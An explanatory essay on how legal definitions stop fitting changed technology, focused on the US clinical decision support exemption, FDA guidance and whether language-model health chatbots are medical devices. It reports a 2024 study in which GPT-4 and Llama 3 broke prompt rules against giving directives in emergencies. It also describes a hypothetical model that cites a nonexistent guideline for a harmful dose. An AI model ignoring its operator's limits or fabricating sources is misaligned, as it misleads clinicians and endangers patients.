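# Legal definitions that stop covering a technology after its capabilities change

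## How a legal definition can stop fitting without being changed

A legal definition sets what a word means within a particular law, and therefore which products, people and activities the law covers. A manufacturer's duties, for example, can depend on whether its machine counts as an "aircraft" or its program as a "medical device". A definition may classify a technology correctly when a legislature adopts it but classify the same technology badly twenty years later, even if its wording has not changed, because the technology can by then do things the drafters did not expect. Legislators and regulators have faced this problem with medical software, drones, crypto-assets, gene-edited plants and, more recently, AI.

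Laws governing technology often use old wording. *The Technology Canon* (Finnegan, 2024) cites two American statutes from 1986, one on electronic surveillance and one on computer hacking, that still govern much of what people do on phones and computers. The United States had about 25,000 cell phone users in 1986. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Favaretto Salvador, 2026) compares 62 works in which scholars describe rules as obsolete, and concludes that a rule becomes obsolete when circumstances change in a way that undermines the assumptions behind it. An old definition can therefore keep working if its assumptions still hold.

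### What a definition does

Someone who wants to know whether a law applies to a product reads the definition first. If the product falls outside it, the inquiry stops before anyone asks whether a licence, a safety test or a duty to report accidents would suit the product, even if it is exactly the sort of thing the legislature was worried about. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for people who draft federal laws, accordingly treats the definition of a law's fundamental term as "equivalent to an application provision", the clause that sets out what the law applies to. Price (2013), in *Wagging, Not Barking*, likewise separates definitions that merely clarify from those that give groups of people rights or obligations. A legal definition can also depart from ordinary usage. Canada's Criminal Code defines "cattle" to include horses, pigs and goats, and that definition applies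 under the Code even though the guide cites it as an example to avoid.

Every definition tests for some feature, which can be called its trigger. Five sorts of trigger come up again and again in laws on technology:

- What the thing does. Canadian law defines a "vessel" as a craft for navigation "without regard to method or lack of propulsion", so a rowing boat and a submarine both qualify. This is a function-based definition.
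- How the thing works, or how somebody made it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered software built with "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I", as Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, quotes it in a later revision of the paper. This is a technology-based definition.
- A number. A Canadian "bus" has more than ten seats.
- The intended purpose, meaning the use for which a maker offers a product, which regulators judge mainly from its claims, labels and marketing. Canada's definition of a diagnostic device turns on what the device is "intended to be used" for.
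- A human role. An American rule of evidence let a business record into court without its author only if, among other things, the record rested on the first-hand observation of someone in a position to know the facts.

The human role is the easiest to overlook, because drafters often do not think of it as a test. Bennett Moses (2007) observes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that all rules contain assumptions about what is possible. For example, traffic law limits how fast a car may go but not how high, because cars do not fly.

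Most definitions bring things into a law, while an exemption takes out things the law would otherwise cover. One sentence can do both. Canada defines an "aircraft" as any machine that gets its support in the atmosphere from reactions of the air, other than one that rides on air it blows against the ground (a hovercraft). Drafters have to word both parts carefully, because loose wording widens the law in the main definition but narrows it in an exemption.

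### How coverage lapses

Suppose that in 1990 a province suffers a run of burglaries by people who briefly borrowed keys and had shops copy them. The province passes a Key Copying Act, which requires every "key duplicator" to register, check each customer's identity and keep a log that the police can inspect. The Act defines a key duplicator as a person who makes a key by machine from an original key in that person's possession, and it exempts anyone who makes twenty or fewer keys a year.

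The legislature is worried about secret copying, and it could have forbidden anyone to copy a key without the consent of the lock's owner. But a shopkeeper can see the key and the machine, not whether the owner has consented. Schuett lists practicability among the requirements for a good legal definition, meaning that people should be able to tell with little effort, from information they normally have, whether a case falls under it. Drafters therefore tend to pick a visible feature that usually accompanies the concern. The drawback, as Bennett Moses explains, is that the link between a rule and its goal is often only probabilistic. In 1990 the link is close, because copying a key takes the key, a machine and some skill, and almost everybody with the machine and the skill runs a shop. The exemption spares a few hobbyists and farm workshops.

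A capability shift is a change in what a technology can do, or in who can do it cheaply, that is large enough to upset an assumption behind the definition. Suppose software then appears that can work out the cuts of a key from a photograph, and a website offers to print the key and post it. A burglar no longer has to borrow the key to copy it. The website is clearly not a key duplicator under the Act, because it never possesses the original. Possession of the original no longer identifies every service a burglar could use to copy a key, so applying the Act gives a clear answer that is wrong in light of the burglaries that prompted the law.

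The website is an example of under-inclusion, because the definition misses something it should cover to serve the rule's purpose. The same Act can also become over-inclusive and cover things that its purpose doesn't require. Suppose locksmiths start to sell keys with a chip, which open nothing until the lock's owner enrols them. A shop that cuts one must still check identities and fill in the log, even though the copy would be useless to a thief.

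The exemption can also fail, by coming to cover too many people. Once a desktop machine that scans and copies a key costs about as much as a toaster, many households own one. Each makes two or three keys a year, and the Act exempts them all. The twenty-key limit, which once exempted a handful of people who did not matter much, now exempts most of the people who copy keys. Strictly, this is a form of under-inclusion, and Bennett Moses notes that a fault in an exception can make a rule badly targeted. It is still useful to treat this problem separately, because the main definition may be sound. The household with the desktop machine does fit the words "key duplicator", so rewriting those words would leave it exempt.

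### Unclear cases and clear ones

Lawyers usually approach this subject through a different example, a rule banning vehicles from a park, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed in 1958. In the passage reproduced in Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*, Hart wrote that the rule plainly forbids an automobile, then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. He argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". The example probably comes partly from a dispute over a new machine, the airplane. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case on whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

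Hart later called this feature of general words their open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he gave two reasons why drafters cannot eliminate it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled what they want. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than cars and buses, but not whether it matters more than letting children use electric toy cars, because nobody thought of them. Officials can avoid that choice by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" permanently, but Hart warned that they would then be settling future cases "in the dark".

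Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same year, put a harder case. Some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is hard to deny as a vehicle, yet keeping it out seems silly. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what the rule is for. Schauer thinks Fuller drew the wrong lesson from a good example. In his view, the truck is troubling only because it is plainly a vehicle, and the rule would have worried no one if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead. The words therefore have a meaning of their own, but following that plain meaning sometimes leads to a poor result.

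Schauer seems right about this, and it is the point that matters most for technology. The key-copying website is a clear case, far from Hart's penumbra. Unclear cases lead to lawsuits and requests for guidance, which make someone think about the new machine, but a case where the law's answer is clear and wrong may lead to neither.

Bennett Moses distinguishes two meanings of "open texture". Hart's kind is partly within a drafter's control, since a longer definition could expressly include or exclude roller skates. Frederick Waismann, the philosopher from whom the term comes, meant a vagueness that no drafting can remove, because a case can always arise that nobody could have provided for, such as a finch that spontaneously explodes. Technology that nobody foresaw causes problems of Waismann's kind, and it is less fair to blame the drafter for them.

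### Four problems that technological change causes

Open texture explains only part of the problem. Bennett Moses examined technologies from railways to genetic testing and sorted the legal problems they raised into four types.

1. A new activity may need a law of its own, whether to restrict it or to encourage it. Railways brought dangers to workers and neighbours that called for new rules.
2. Existing law may become uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two women, and a rule that gave custody to the "mother" no longer pointed to one person.
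3. Existing rules may become over-inclusive or under-inclusive. The evidence rule on business records called for the original entry or the first permanent copy, and computer systems overwrite their entries constantly. Many courts altered the rule to let printouts in. For the park, Bennett Moses imagines silent "bubble cars" that bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, which the ban would still catch, and noisy "hover cars" that pass overhead, which it might not.
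4. Rules may become obsolete, because people have stopped doing what the rule regulates, because the facts that justified it have changed, or because enforcing it has come to cost too much. California presumed from 1872 that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, a presumption that made less sense once blood tests could rule him out.

A lapsed definition belongs mostly under the third heading, but the categories overlap. Bennett Moses classifies the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as obsolete. Congress passed it so that copyright owners would receive payment for digital copying, which then meant digital tape, and the Act brings them nothing for the far larger volume of copying over the internet. One could equally call that under-inclusion. Friedman's shorter list, in *Does technology require new law?*, includes a problem that fits both descriptions,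 which is that technology can change the facts a law tacitly depends on and leave its categories obsolete or even meaningless. Favaretto Salvador makes a more useful distinction between a gap in the law, where no rule covers the matter, and an obsolete rule, which is still in force but fails.

### Defiance, weak enforcement and deregulation

A technology can also be effectively free of a law whose definition still covers it, for several reasons that call for different remedies. One is open defiance. In April 1986 a man who called himself Captain Midnight broke into the satellite signal of HBO, an American film channel, to complain on screen about its monthly price. According to Finnegan, the law did cover this, though only as the misdemeanour of transmitting without a licence. Another reason is weak enforcement. A speed limit still binds a driver who has a radar detector, but the police find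 the driver harder to catch. An agency may also announce that it will not apply a rule to certain things the rule still covers, which is called enforcement discretion.

In deliberate deregulation, unlike a lapse, the legislature changes the definition itself. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) concerns one example, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, in which Congress removed certain medical software functions from the legal definition of a "device". A lapse also differs from a loophole. A tax lawyer who restructures a client's affairs intends to make a provision under-inclusive, but Bennett Moses points out that the inventors of railways and genetic tests had no such aim. The distinction can blur over time, since a firm that falls outside a law by accident may take care to stay there.

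### Why a lapse can go unnoticed

Captain Midnight exposed a gap in the law on television, and Congress made interference with communications satellites a felony before the end of the year. Lapsed definitions seldom get that much publicity. They are an example of what political scientists call policy drift, in which a policy's effects change while its formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) contrasts drift with conversion, where officials reinterpret an old rule for a new purpose, and with layering, where they add a new policy on top of the old one. Unlike conversion and layering, drift happens without anyone acting, and by the time people recognise it, those who gain from it may be strong enough to block an update. Drift can expand a policy or shrink it, just as a definition can come to cover too much or too little.

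Galvin and Hacker studied American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, where the changes outside the law took decades. A new technical capability can spread in a year or two, so their finding that drift is gradual may apply less well to technology than their finding that it is hard to see.

Another reason for the silence is that much of what a regulator knows about a product comes from reports that the law obliges its maker to file, and a maker outside the law files none. In the key example, registered shops would log fewer copies each year as customers moved to the website, and an official who read the logs might well conclude that the Act was working. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has acknowledged a similar problem with the software that Congress removed from the definition of a device in 2016. According to the law firm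 Hall Render (2026), the agency found more benefits than risks overall in its 2024 report, but conceded that harmful events may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them for software outside the definition. For its next report, the agency has had to ask the public for information on patient safety, in a request posted in July 2026 on the FDA's *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026). Congress removed that software knowingly and required the agency to report on the results. When a definition lapses by accident, there is no such requirement, so the regulator receives no reports and has no occasion to look for them.

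## Clinical decision support: the 2016 US exemption and language models

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals make decisions about a patient's care. In the United States, some of it counts as a medical device, so its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The rest falls under an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Congress wrote the exemption with fairly narrow programs in mind. Large language models, which can write an answer to almost any question, reached clinics some years later. Whether they fit the exemption depends largely on how one interprets a few words of it.

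### The software Congress exempted

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, includes a list from a 2014 federal report of what people then meant by clinical decision support. The list includes computerised alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, order sets (bundles of tests and treatments that can be ordered together), patient summaries, documentation templates, help with diagnosis, and reference material. A program might warn a doctor who prescribes the wrong kind of beta blocker to a patient with asthma, or point out that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test. Programs like these compare an entry in the patient's record with a written rule, and a doctor who doubts the warning can look up the rule.

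The legal status of this software was unclear before 2016. The statute defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, which is arguably the purpose of much decision support software. *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (Shapiro and Newberger, 2017) reports that the FDA had been considering guidance for years without issuing a draft. The agency's 2015 guidance on mobile apps suggested that it meant to regulate software that gave a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) traces the exemption to a House bill of October 2013 and a Senate bill of April 2015, both intended to give developers certainty and spare lower-risk software from needless regulation.

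While the final bill was on its way to the Senate, a commentator quoted in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* described the thinking behind the bill as a "common-sense notion" that the FDA has no reason to regulate software if the physician has all the underlying information and can double-check its recommendation. In that case, the commentator reasoned, the software is only supporting the physician's own practice.

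### Four conditions and their assumptions

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to a software function only if all of these are true:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes readings.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as published studies and practice guidelines.
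3. The maker intends it to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Congress kept images and signals out of the exemption because the FDA had long regulated software such as programs that mark suspicious lesions on scans. Shapiro and Newberger point out that without this condition, a maker could have argued that such software counted as decision support. The condition seems to rest on the assumption that the difficult interpretation happens where a machine takes readings from the body, and that by the time a finding is written in the record, a person or a regulated device has already interpreted the readings.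 The FDA accordingly treats a radiologist's written report as medical information and the scan itself as an image. It also treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, so a doctor can give the same model either the report or the scan. Even a model that takes in only text may not meet this condition, because text can contain a pattern. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, which it may take from a patient's electronic record. A model that summarises a long hospital stay will be given many such series of readings. Even so, this condition has held up better than the others, because anyone can see what goes into the software.

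The FDA interprets the requirement of medical information to mean general information that someone has independently verified and validated. The maker of a drug interaction checker can list its sources. A language model also draws on its training text, and its developer usually cannot say which documents shaped a particular answer. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that writes a specific diagnosis using information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A product that makes the model search a fixed library of guidelines is therefore more likely to meet the requirement than one that answers from training alone. However, the law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on novel data, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

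The condition about recommendations is meant for advice that a trained reader will weigh against other information. The FDA interprets it to allow a list of options, ranked or not, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." Makers of older software chose the form of the output at the design stage, so a program built to show a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, always shows one. The form of a language model's output depends on what the user asks. A doctor who asks what might explain a fever and a rash will probably get a list, but if she then asks which antibiotic to give and how much, she will probably get an instruction. The model also has no sure way to verify that she is a doctor, and software that gives such recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exemption.

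### What counts as the basis for a recommendation

Lawyers doubted the independent-review condition from the start. In January 2017 Shapiro and Newberger wrote that it surely did not require a doctor to understand the software's code, only the clinical basis of the recommendation, and that links to the literature might often be enough. But they asked what a doctor would need to see if the software had derived its advice from large numbers of hospital records. They also found the test awkward because decision support is valuable partly for passing the best doctors' knowledge on to other doctors, who are the most likely to rely on it.

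Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models fail the condition if one takes it seriously. A model's answer comes from a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can usefully inspect. The model will give reasons if the doctor asks for them, but those reasons are further output and need not describe how it reached the answer. It may cite a source that does not exist or, worse, a real one that does not support the claim. A single, confidently worded recommendation can also hide how uncertain the calculation was.

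Whether Xu is right depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that produced the recommendation, language models fail the condition, and arguably so does a lot of older statistical software. If it means the grounds that justify the recommendation, a model can meet the condition even though nobody understands how it works, because a doctor can check a dose against the drug's label however the software arrived at it. The second reading better fits the condition's stated aim, which is that the doctor should not rely primarily on the software.

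The FDA tends toward the same view. It recommends that developers describe in plain language their general approach, which may include AI techniques, along with the data behind it and the results of validation. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting that March, an official said that software built on a language model "may meet this criterion" if it enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations well enough. The agency does not accept every disclosure. In one of its examples, a program trained by its developer on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it considered, which variables mattered most, or whether the results would apply to other patients.

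A weakness of the more generous reading is that it relies on someone to check the model's recommendation. Xu describes a hypothetical 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg, has poor kidney function and needs the anticoagulant apixaban. The drug's prescribing information calls for the lower dose if a patient meets at least two of three criteria on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The model recommends the higher dose and cites a guideline that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient bleeds severely. The doctor could have caught the error by reading the prescribing information, as Congress assumed a doctor would. An older program would have shown the doctor the rule it was applying, but with the language model the doctor has to find out whether the rule exists. The model's well-written explanation gives the doctor little reason to check.

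### A test of two models in 2024

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) reports an experiment directly relevant to the condition about recommendations. The researchers tested whether the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 would stay within the exemption when told to. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model as a decision support device.

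The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation, and had to follow two rules. It could only support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and its advice could not replace or direct the professional's judgment. They added that a specific diagnosis or directive would break the rules, especially in an urgent case. They then asked about preventive care, next about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally added a plea from a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each set of requests five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

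All the final answers about preventive care followed the rules, although in four runs Llama 3 began to write device-like advice, meaning advice that named a specific diagnosis or treatment, and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like. The researchers had designed the intern's plea to make the models break the rules, but it led to fewer device-like answers, 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

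*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, concludes in its abstract that the results suggest a need for regulation if anyone formally deploys such models in clinical care. Both models tested are now long out of date, and the percentages cannot be assumed to apply to their successors. The test also covered only part of the exemption, since the prompt did not mention independent review. "Device-like" describes the text the models produced and does not settle a product's legal status, which depends on the use its maker intends. *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, published by Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Weissman is a senior fellow, says such tools would probably count as devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

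It is also unclear whether the models behaved badly. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, and much of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. That judgment seems generous, since their table lists aspirin among Llama 3's suggestions for an overdose. Still, a model that responded to a cardiac arrest with a balanced list of options would have followed the rules but been less useful. The maker of a single-function program can avoid this conflict by keeping the program out of emergencies. That is hard to do with a language model, and the experiment showed that an instruction in the prompt was not a reliable way to do it, at least in 2024.

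### How the FDA's reading has moved

The wording of the four conditions has not changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation of what they cover has. The agency issued a first draft of its guidance in December 2017, a revised draft in September 2019, a final version in September 2022 and the current version in January 2026, according to slides that two FDA officials presented at the March meeting (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The law firm Cooley (2023) announced a "big shift" in the title of a client alert, but observed that the drafts and the 2022 version all cited the same statutory language. In Galvin and Hacker's terms this is conversion, because officials reinterpreted what an old text covers.

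In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) recounts that software counted as a device if it gave a single output instead of a list of options. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease was also a device, because the FDA regarded the score as a specific diagnostic output. Medical information about a patient meant the kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients, but it was unclear what that included. The FDA also held that software for urgent decisions failed the condition about recommendations.

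On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a revised version of its guidance without seeking public comment, then reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover wording about urgent decisions. The main change is that the FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion when software recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. This can cover software that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. In the FDA's view, such software still fails the condition about recommendations and is still a device, although commentary such as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* has sometimes described it as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not widen its reading of that condition instead, and note that enforcement discretion lets it withdraw the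 concession later.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed little in practice. The agency moved its objection from the condition about recommendations to the independent-review condition, arguing that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it says grows under time pressure. The objection fits the independent-review condition better because time affects whether someone can review a recommendation, while the condition about recommendations doesn't mention time. But the evidence the FDA cites is thin. Cooley complains that the agency still supports the point with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

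### A risk calculator that changes status

One of the FDA's examples of the new policy is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for the hormone BNP. Under the 2022 guidance, the program was a regulated device because it produced a risk score. It is still a device under the new policy, but the FDA no longer actively regulates it. Two small changes would bring it back under active regulation.

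| Version of the program | Why it falls outside the exemption | FDA's position since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts risk of future cardiovascular events | Gives one specific output | Enforcement discretion |
| Same, but for the next 24 hours | Also leaves too little time for independent review | Active regulation |
| Same as the original, plus genetic variants with no established relevance | Also analyses a pattern, and uses data that do not qualify as medical information | Active regulation |

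Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell from the 24-hour version what period would be long enough. Asked about this at the March meeting, FDA said that the 24-hour version fails because the decision in that use is urgent, but that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails. The number is therefore only an example, and a developer has to judge how quickly a doctor would need to act.

This is manageable for a company that sells a risk calculator, because it chooses the time horizon and the inputs once and can ask the FDA about them. With a language model, the doctor chooses them during the conversation. She might ask about the next ten years, then about tonight, then paste in a genetic report, covering all three rows of the table in the same software. For products with several functions, the Cures Act bars the FDA from regulating the exempt ones but lets it consider how they affect the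 rest. That works if someone can identify the functions in advance. Akin Gump wrote in 2017 that the Act left open where a "product" begins and ends when it is not a physical object, and a general-purpose model raises the same difficulty about a "function".

### Too narrow or too generous

Industry complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that Congress had not set. McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that it "set a dismal record for pushback". According to Covington, the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The FDA appeared to put much weight on the plural in "recommendations", which seemed to require developers to offer a list of options even where good practice left only one. Many people thought this went further than Congress had intended. Industry still wants the FDA to keep to the statutory definition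 of a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to an FDA discussion paper, asked the agency not to use the word "device" for software functions outside that definition.

The critics have the better argument about lists. A doctor can review one recommendation with its reasons at least as easily as five, and adding inferior options to the list would protect nobody. The FDA has mostly accepted this in practice but has not changed its interpretation of the statute.

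The opposite concern is that the 2026 guidance relaxes oversight too much. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies and welcome much of the revision, still ask whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety by allowing inadequately validated software to give doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses. The independent-review condition offers some protection, since the FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies to the user. But doctors must then assess that validation themselves, with less time and information than the FDA would have had in a review before sale. Neither side provides figures on patients harmed or helped.

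### The power to bring software back

Congress did foresee that it might have exempted something dangerous. Under section 520(o)(3) the FDA can return decision support software to the definition of a device if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. As Shapiro and Newberger explain, the agency has to consider four things:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software did not work as intended;
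- how far the maker means the software to support a professional's judgment;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation;
- who will use the software, and where.

The FDA must then publish a proposed order with its reasons and evidence, and allow at least 30 days for comment before making the order final. The same power covers exempt patient records and software that stores or displays test results, but not billing systems or software for healthy living. Separately, the FDA can regulate exempt software that meets the criteria for Class III, the class of devices that need premarket approval.

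FDA describes the power in a footnote to the 2026 guidance and mentions no order made under it. This suggests that the agency has rarely or never used the power, though a footnote would not necessarily list such orders. The difficulty of using it might explain why. Akin Gump predicted in 2017 that the process would be cumbersome and perhaps too slow to address a particular concern. It also pointed out that the power depends on serious harm, which makes it hard to use against software that simply doesn't work. The agency also has to produce evidence about products whose makers send it no reports.

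The FDA's power to withdraw the exemption by order may matter less for language models than it appears to, because the agency needs it only for software that meets all four conditions for the exemption. A model that does not let a doctor review the basis for its advice was never exempt, so the FDA can treat it as a device without an order, provided that its maker intends it for a medical use.

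## Medical software defined by its intended purpose

The decision support exemption matters only to software that would otherwise be a medical device under a much older definition. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "other similar or related article" whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It excludes articles that work mainly through chemical action, which are usually drugs. This definition has worked well for most software. General-purpose AI models are a harder case, because a maker can offer one to the public without claiming any medical purpose for it.

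### How the definition took in software

The list in section 201(h) does not include software. This hardly mattered while medical programs ran inside scanners and infusion pumps, because the machine was a device and the program was a component of it. Later, medical programs began to run on ordinary computers and phones. An app that calculates an insulin dose has no hardware of its own, but its maker intends it for treating diabetes, just as the maker of a dedicated dose calculator would. The catch-all at the end of the list covered both, so Congress never had to add software to the list. The definition now mentions software only to exclude some of it, which would have been unnecessary if the definition did not already cover software.

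In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European and Japanese authorities, named such programs "software as a medical device". The term means software that its maker intends for one or more medical purposes and that performs them "without being part of a hardware medical device". The definition does not depend on how the program works. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) likewise treats the medical purpose, not the underlying technique, as the main consideration. A formula in a spreadsheet and a neural network can therefore both be devices, and regulators needed no new definition when machine learning arrived. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. It does not typically regulate AI for scheduling or billing, because those purposes are not medical (Bipartisan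 Policy Center, 2025).

However, the definition and the review system built on it depend on two assumptions. The first is that if a product has a medical function, its maker states a medical purpose for it. The second is that the product on sale remains the one the regulator reviewed.

### A chatbot whose maker disclaims diagnosis

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the company offers help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, reports that OpenAI's announcement also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

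That sentence doesn't stop a user from uploading a blood test, describing a lingering cough and asking what is wrong. A model trained on a vast range of text can discuss symptoms without anyone building a diagnostic function. The maker of an older symptom checker had to write its medical rules and then advertise it as a symptom checker to find users, so the maker's description was good evidence of what the product did. The maker of a general-purpose model can disclaim diagnosis and will probably lose few customers, because people already know they can ask it anything.

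The Harvard commentary argues that ChatGPT Health is a device despite the disclaimer. When the FDA judges intended use, it can look beyond marketing to any other relevant source, including the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that users routinely ask its original chatbot about health. The commentary argues that if the company then sells a health product without guardrails against diagnostic questions, the lack of guardrails is part of the design and shows the product's intended use.

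Part of this argument is far too broad. The makers of ordinary ChatGPT and of search engines also know that their products answer health questions, yet hardly anyone would call a search engine a medical device. The design of ChatGPT Health is more persuasive evidence. It fits its answers to a particular person's records, whereas a medical website such as WebMD shows every reader the same page. A company that builds a product to interpret someone's test results plausibly intends it to influence what that person does about them. But explaining a result is not quite the same as diagnosing a disease, and a court might accept OpenAI's distinction.

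*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, a Reason magazine article on mental health apps that predates ChatGPT Health, argues against regulating such products as medical devices. The apps it defends offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, and their makers do not claim to treat any condition. Rejoyn and DaylightRx, by contrast, are devices because their makers market them as treatments for diagnosed conditions. The article supports this distinction because device makers pay an annual registration fee of $11,423 plus much larger compliance costs, while many people who use the free or cheap apps cannot find a therapist.

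The worry about cost is reasonable, but the article's evidence weakens its account of what the apps do. It cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of one chatbot, Therabot, as proof of the technology's value. A product that reliably does that is treating depression in the ordinary sense, whatever its maker claims. Reason's argument also relies partly on the apps not tailoring medical interventions to the user, which makes it weaker for ChatGPT Health than for a mindfulness app.

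Some chatbots are medical devices on either view. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert's *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (2025) examines a blood pressure app with an estimated five million or more downloads. After a disclaimer, the app offered a choice of "AI Doctor" characters, each labelled as a specialist, that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to suggest diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers posed as a user with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and did not mention a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. The researchers concluded that the app qualified as a device because of its claimed medical purpose, but neither it nor any of the 15 other language-model health products they listed was approved as a device in the EU or the United States. The existing definition already covered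 the blood pressure app, at least, so the failure in that case was one of enforcement.

### The wellness policy

The FDA has long left low-risk products alone if their makers promote them only for general wellness. In January 2026 it widened this policy to include some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose with non-invasive sensors, if the maker offers the readings for wellness and does not connect them to diagnosing or managing a disease. Six months earlier, the agency had sent a warning letter to Whoop, a fitness band maker, arguing that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency had inferred a medical purpose from the function itself. The revised policy gives more weight to what the maker says, which makes it easier to apply and plan around.

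Generative AI has already appeared in this category. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses a user's data and writes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it had not needed to submit the feature for review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", because companies choose uses that do not trigger the device rules. Experts at an FDA advisory meeting on digital mental health in November 2025 asked for a clearer line between devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

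### The European version of the test

European law also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it allows fewer kinds of evidence for that purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the evidence is the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation. The Harvard argument from foreseeable use would therefore be harder to make in Europe. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Its drafters presumably had word processors and spreadsheets in mind. Unlike a word processor, a language model that a hospital uses to write letters can also suggest a diagnosis.

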